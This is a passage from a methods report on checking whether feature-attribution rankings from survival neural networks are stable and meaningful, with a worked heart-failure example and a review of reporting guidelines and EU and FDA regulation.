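The analyst trains and explains a network on each of perhaps 50 simulated datasets, using the same settings as for the real data. Applying the explanation method directly to g* gives the ranking a perfectly trained network would have. The analyst then reports the share of datasets in which each planted feature ranks above all the features without an effect.

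The planted effects should be as small as those discussed in the report. With 242 deaths, as in the bone-metastasis study, the log hazard ratio for one standard deviation of an uncorrelated feature has a standard error of about 1/√242, or 0.064. A Cox model would usually detect a hazard ratio of 1.3 (log 0.26) but would often miss one of 1.1 (log 0.10). Recovering a planted hazard ratio of 2 would therefore only weakly support most of that study's ranking.

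Passing the simulation test means the procedure can recover effects of the simulated kind and size from this many patients. It doesn't show that the real effects resemble the simulated ones. If urea often outranks creatinine in the simulations, their order in the real data shouldn't be interpreted.

### Comparing with permutation importance

The analyst should also compute a measure that, unlike LIME and gradients, uses patients' actual outcomes. One such measure is permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled among patients. Langbein and colleagues show how to adapt it to survival models. The analyst can report this loss as the increase in the Brier score at the chosen horizon, with a bootstrap interval.

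If a feature has a high attribution and shuffling its values clearly increases the error, the report can say that the feature helps this network predict. If the error doesn't increase, the network may have learned a chance pattern in the training data. The attribution and shuffling rankings needn't match exactly, because they measure different things.

The analyst should shuffle closely related features together, keeping each patient's values paired. Shuffling haemoglobin without haematocrit, for example, would create combinations of values that no patient could have. A remove-and-retrain test should also drop related features together, because a retrained network can use one in place of the other.

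### Subgroups and horizons

Finally, the analyst repeats the ranking for subgroups chosen in advance and at each time horizon that matters for a decision. DeepSurv's C-index in the bone-metastasis study was 0.832 for patients with low-risk primary tumours and 0.746 for the others. The researchers note that expected survival at 90 and 180 days is central to choosing between one radiation session and several, so a one-year ranking may not suit that decision.

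The report should give the difference in each feature's score between subgroups, with a bootstrap interval. A difference in rank alone is weak evidence, because features with close scores swap places easily. Both subgroups need the same reference patient. If each subgroup used its own average patient, integrated gradients would give tumour type a score of zero in both, because tumour type doesn't vary within either subgroup.

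The report should print separate rankings if the scores clearly differ. Otherwise, it can state that there was no clear difference, though one could be missed if the subgroups are small.

### From attributions to a final table

Suppose a DeepSurv network for heart failure has passed the comparison with a Cox model and the tests on new patients. The analyst calculates integrated gradients of the log-risk score, with an average patient as the baseline. To keep the example short, the test set has four patients.

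| Patient | Performance status | Age | Creatinine | Urea | Sodium | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3 | +0.70 | +0.30 | −0.50 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

The analyst groups creatinine and urea as kidney function and adds up their attributions for each patient, which gives +0.40, −0.20, −0.40 and +0.40. The mean absolute value is 0.35, compared with 0.65 for performance status, 0.30 for age, 0.08 for sodium and 0.05 for noise.

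This network puts kidney function ahead of age. The analyst then retrains it 100 times and gets the following orders.

| Order, from highest score to lowest | Networks |
| --- | --- |
| Performance status, kidney function, age, sodium, noise | 40 |
| Performance status, age, kidney function, sodium, noise | 28 |
| Performance status, kidney function, age, noise, sodium | 16 |
| Performance status, age, kidney function, noise, sodium | 14 |
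| Kidney function, performance status, age, sodium, noise | 2 |

Performance status ranks above kidney function in 98 of the 100 networks, so that order is stable. Kidney function ranks above age in only 58, a flip rate of 42%, so the analyst reports the two as tied. Sodium scores higher than noise in 70 networks, fewer than the required 95.

| Place | Feature | 95% range of ranks | Outscored noise |
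| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Performance status | 1 | 100% |
| Tied for second | Kidney function (creatinine and urea) | 2–3 | 100% |
| Tied for second | Age | 2–3 | 100% |
| Not ranked | Sodium | 4–5 | 70% |

If the other checks also succeed, a report could honestly print this sentence:

> Performance status contributed most to predicted risk in 98 of 100 retrained networks. Kidney function and age tied for second, and sodium was not clearly more important than noise. These results describe the networks' predictions, not the causes of death.

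Caraker and colleagues suggest similar wording for correlated features, but they also call such features "interchangeable contributors". A tie doesn't justify that label, because two features can have similar scores but carry different information. Ties can also form chains, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A clearly outranks C. In that case, the report should print the flip rates instead of grouping the features.

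### Which thresholds rest on evidence

Some of these thresholds follow from a calculation, while others are judgements that a hospital could reasonably change.

| Threshold | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Interval for the network's advantage over a Cox model excludes zero | Calculation, but the size of a worthwhile advantage is a judgement |
| Acceptable calibration error | Judgement, depending on the decision |
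| 5% error rate for repeated explanations | Goldwasser and Hooker's test achieves this rate, but choosing 5% is a convention |
| 100 retrained networks | Calculation from the margin of error |
| Flip rate of at most 10% for a stable order | Judgement, with the same cut-off as Caraker and colleagues |
| Outscoring noise in 95% of networks | Calculation of the false-positive rate |
| Recovering planted effects in, say, 90% of datasets | Judgement |

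None of these thresholds comes from evidence that patients do better when a ranking meets it.

### How much checking each use needs

For debugging, it is enough to keep the settings fixed and repeat the explanations. A developer who finds a hospital code near the top of the ranking will inspect the data next, so a false alarm does little harm. The ranking should come from the exact network being debugged.

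A ranking meant to generate hypotheses needs the full set of checks, because other researchers may spend years following it up. External validation can wait if the report states that the finding comes from one hospital, but the follow-up study must use new data.

A bedside display usually shows attributions for one patient, and these can be unstable even when the group ranking is stable. Caraker and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, individual rankings are on average at least as unstable across retrained models as group rankings. The hospital should therefore repeat the explanation and retraining checks for individual patients, in addition to the group checks, and then test the display in a trial.

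No attribution ranking can justify dropping a blood test. A hospital would have to retrain the network without all the tests it wants to drop, then show on new patients that accuracy and calibration stay within a margin of the original network's, chosen in advance. Doctors may also need the test for other reasons. A potassium test, for example, could add nothing to a survival prediction and still be essential for prescribing a heart drug safely.

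### What guidelines and regulators ask

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that studies of clinical prediction models should report. None requires feature attributions or a ranking. Several help readers judge a ranking, including the items on how and when researchers measured each feature, how they built the model, how it performs in key subgroups, and where to find the code. Researchers should also provide enough of the model for others to make predictions with it, which would let another team recompute a LIME ranking. Still, a study can follow the whole checklist and report a ranking from one run of one network. Collins and colleagues say the checklist sets minimum standards for reporting and is not a tool for judging quality.

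The European Union's AI Act classes software that is itself a medical device as high-risk if it needs a third-party conformity assessment, according to the International Bar Association. The high-risk rules will apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. They will apply to stand-alone systems in the high-risk areas listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The amendment that set these dates came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports.

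Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Its instructions for use must describe, where applicable, any capabilities that help explain that output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Neither article prescribes LIME, gradients or a feature ranking. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for systems in the Annex III areas, so it doesn't generally cover a survival network regulated as a medical device.

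Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 obliges providers to disclose unstable rankings as "known and foreseeable circumstances". The provision they cite covers circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Their reading is open to dispute because retrained networks can produce different feature rankings while predicting equally well. It is more plausible if the product itself displays the ranking.

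*Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 29 January 2026, describes which software for clinicians falls outside the agency's device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends giving them a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and telling them about missing inputs for the patient. It doesn't ask for feature attributions. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

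One of the FDA's examples is software that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software if a clinician reviews the output and the other conditions are met. If the software also analysed medical images, the FDA would still regulate it as a device. Images give a network its best chance of beating a Cox model, but they can also bring it under stricter regulation.
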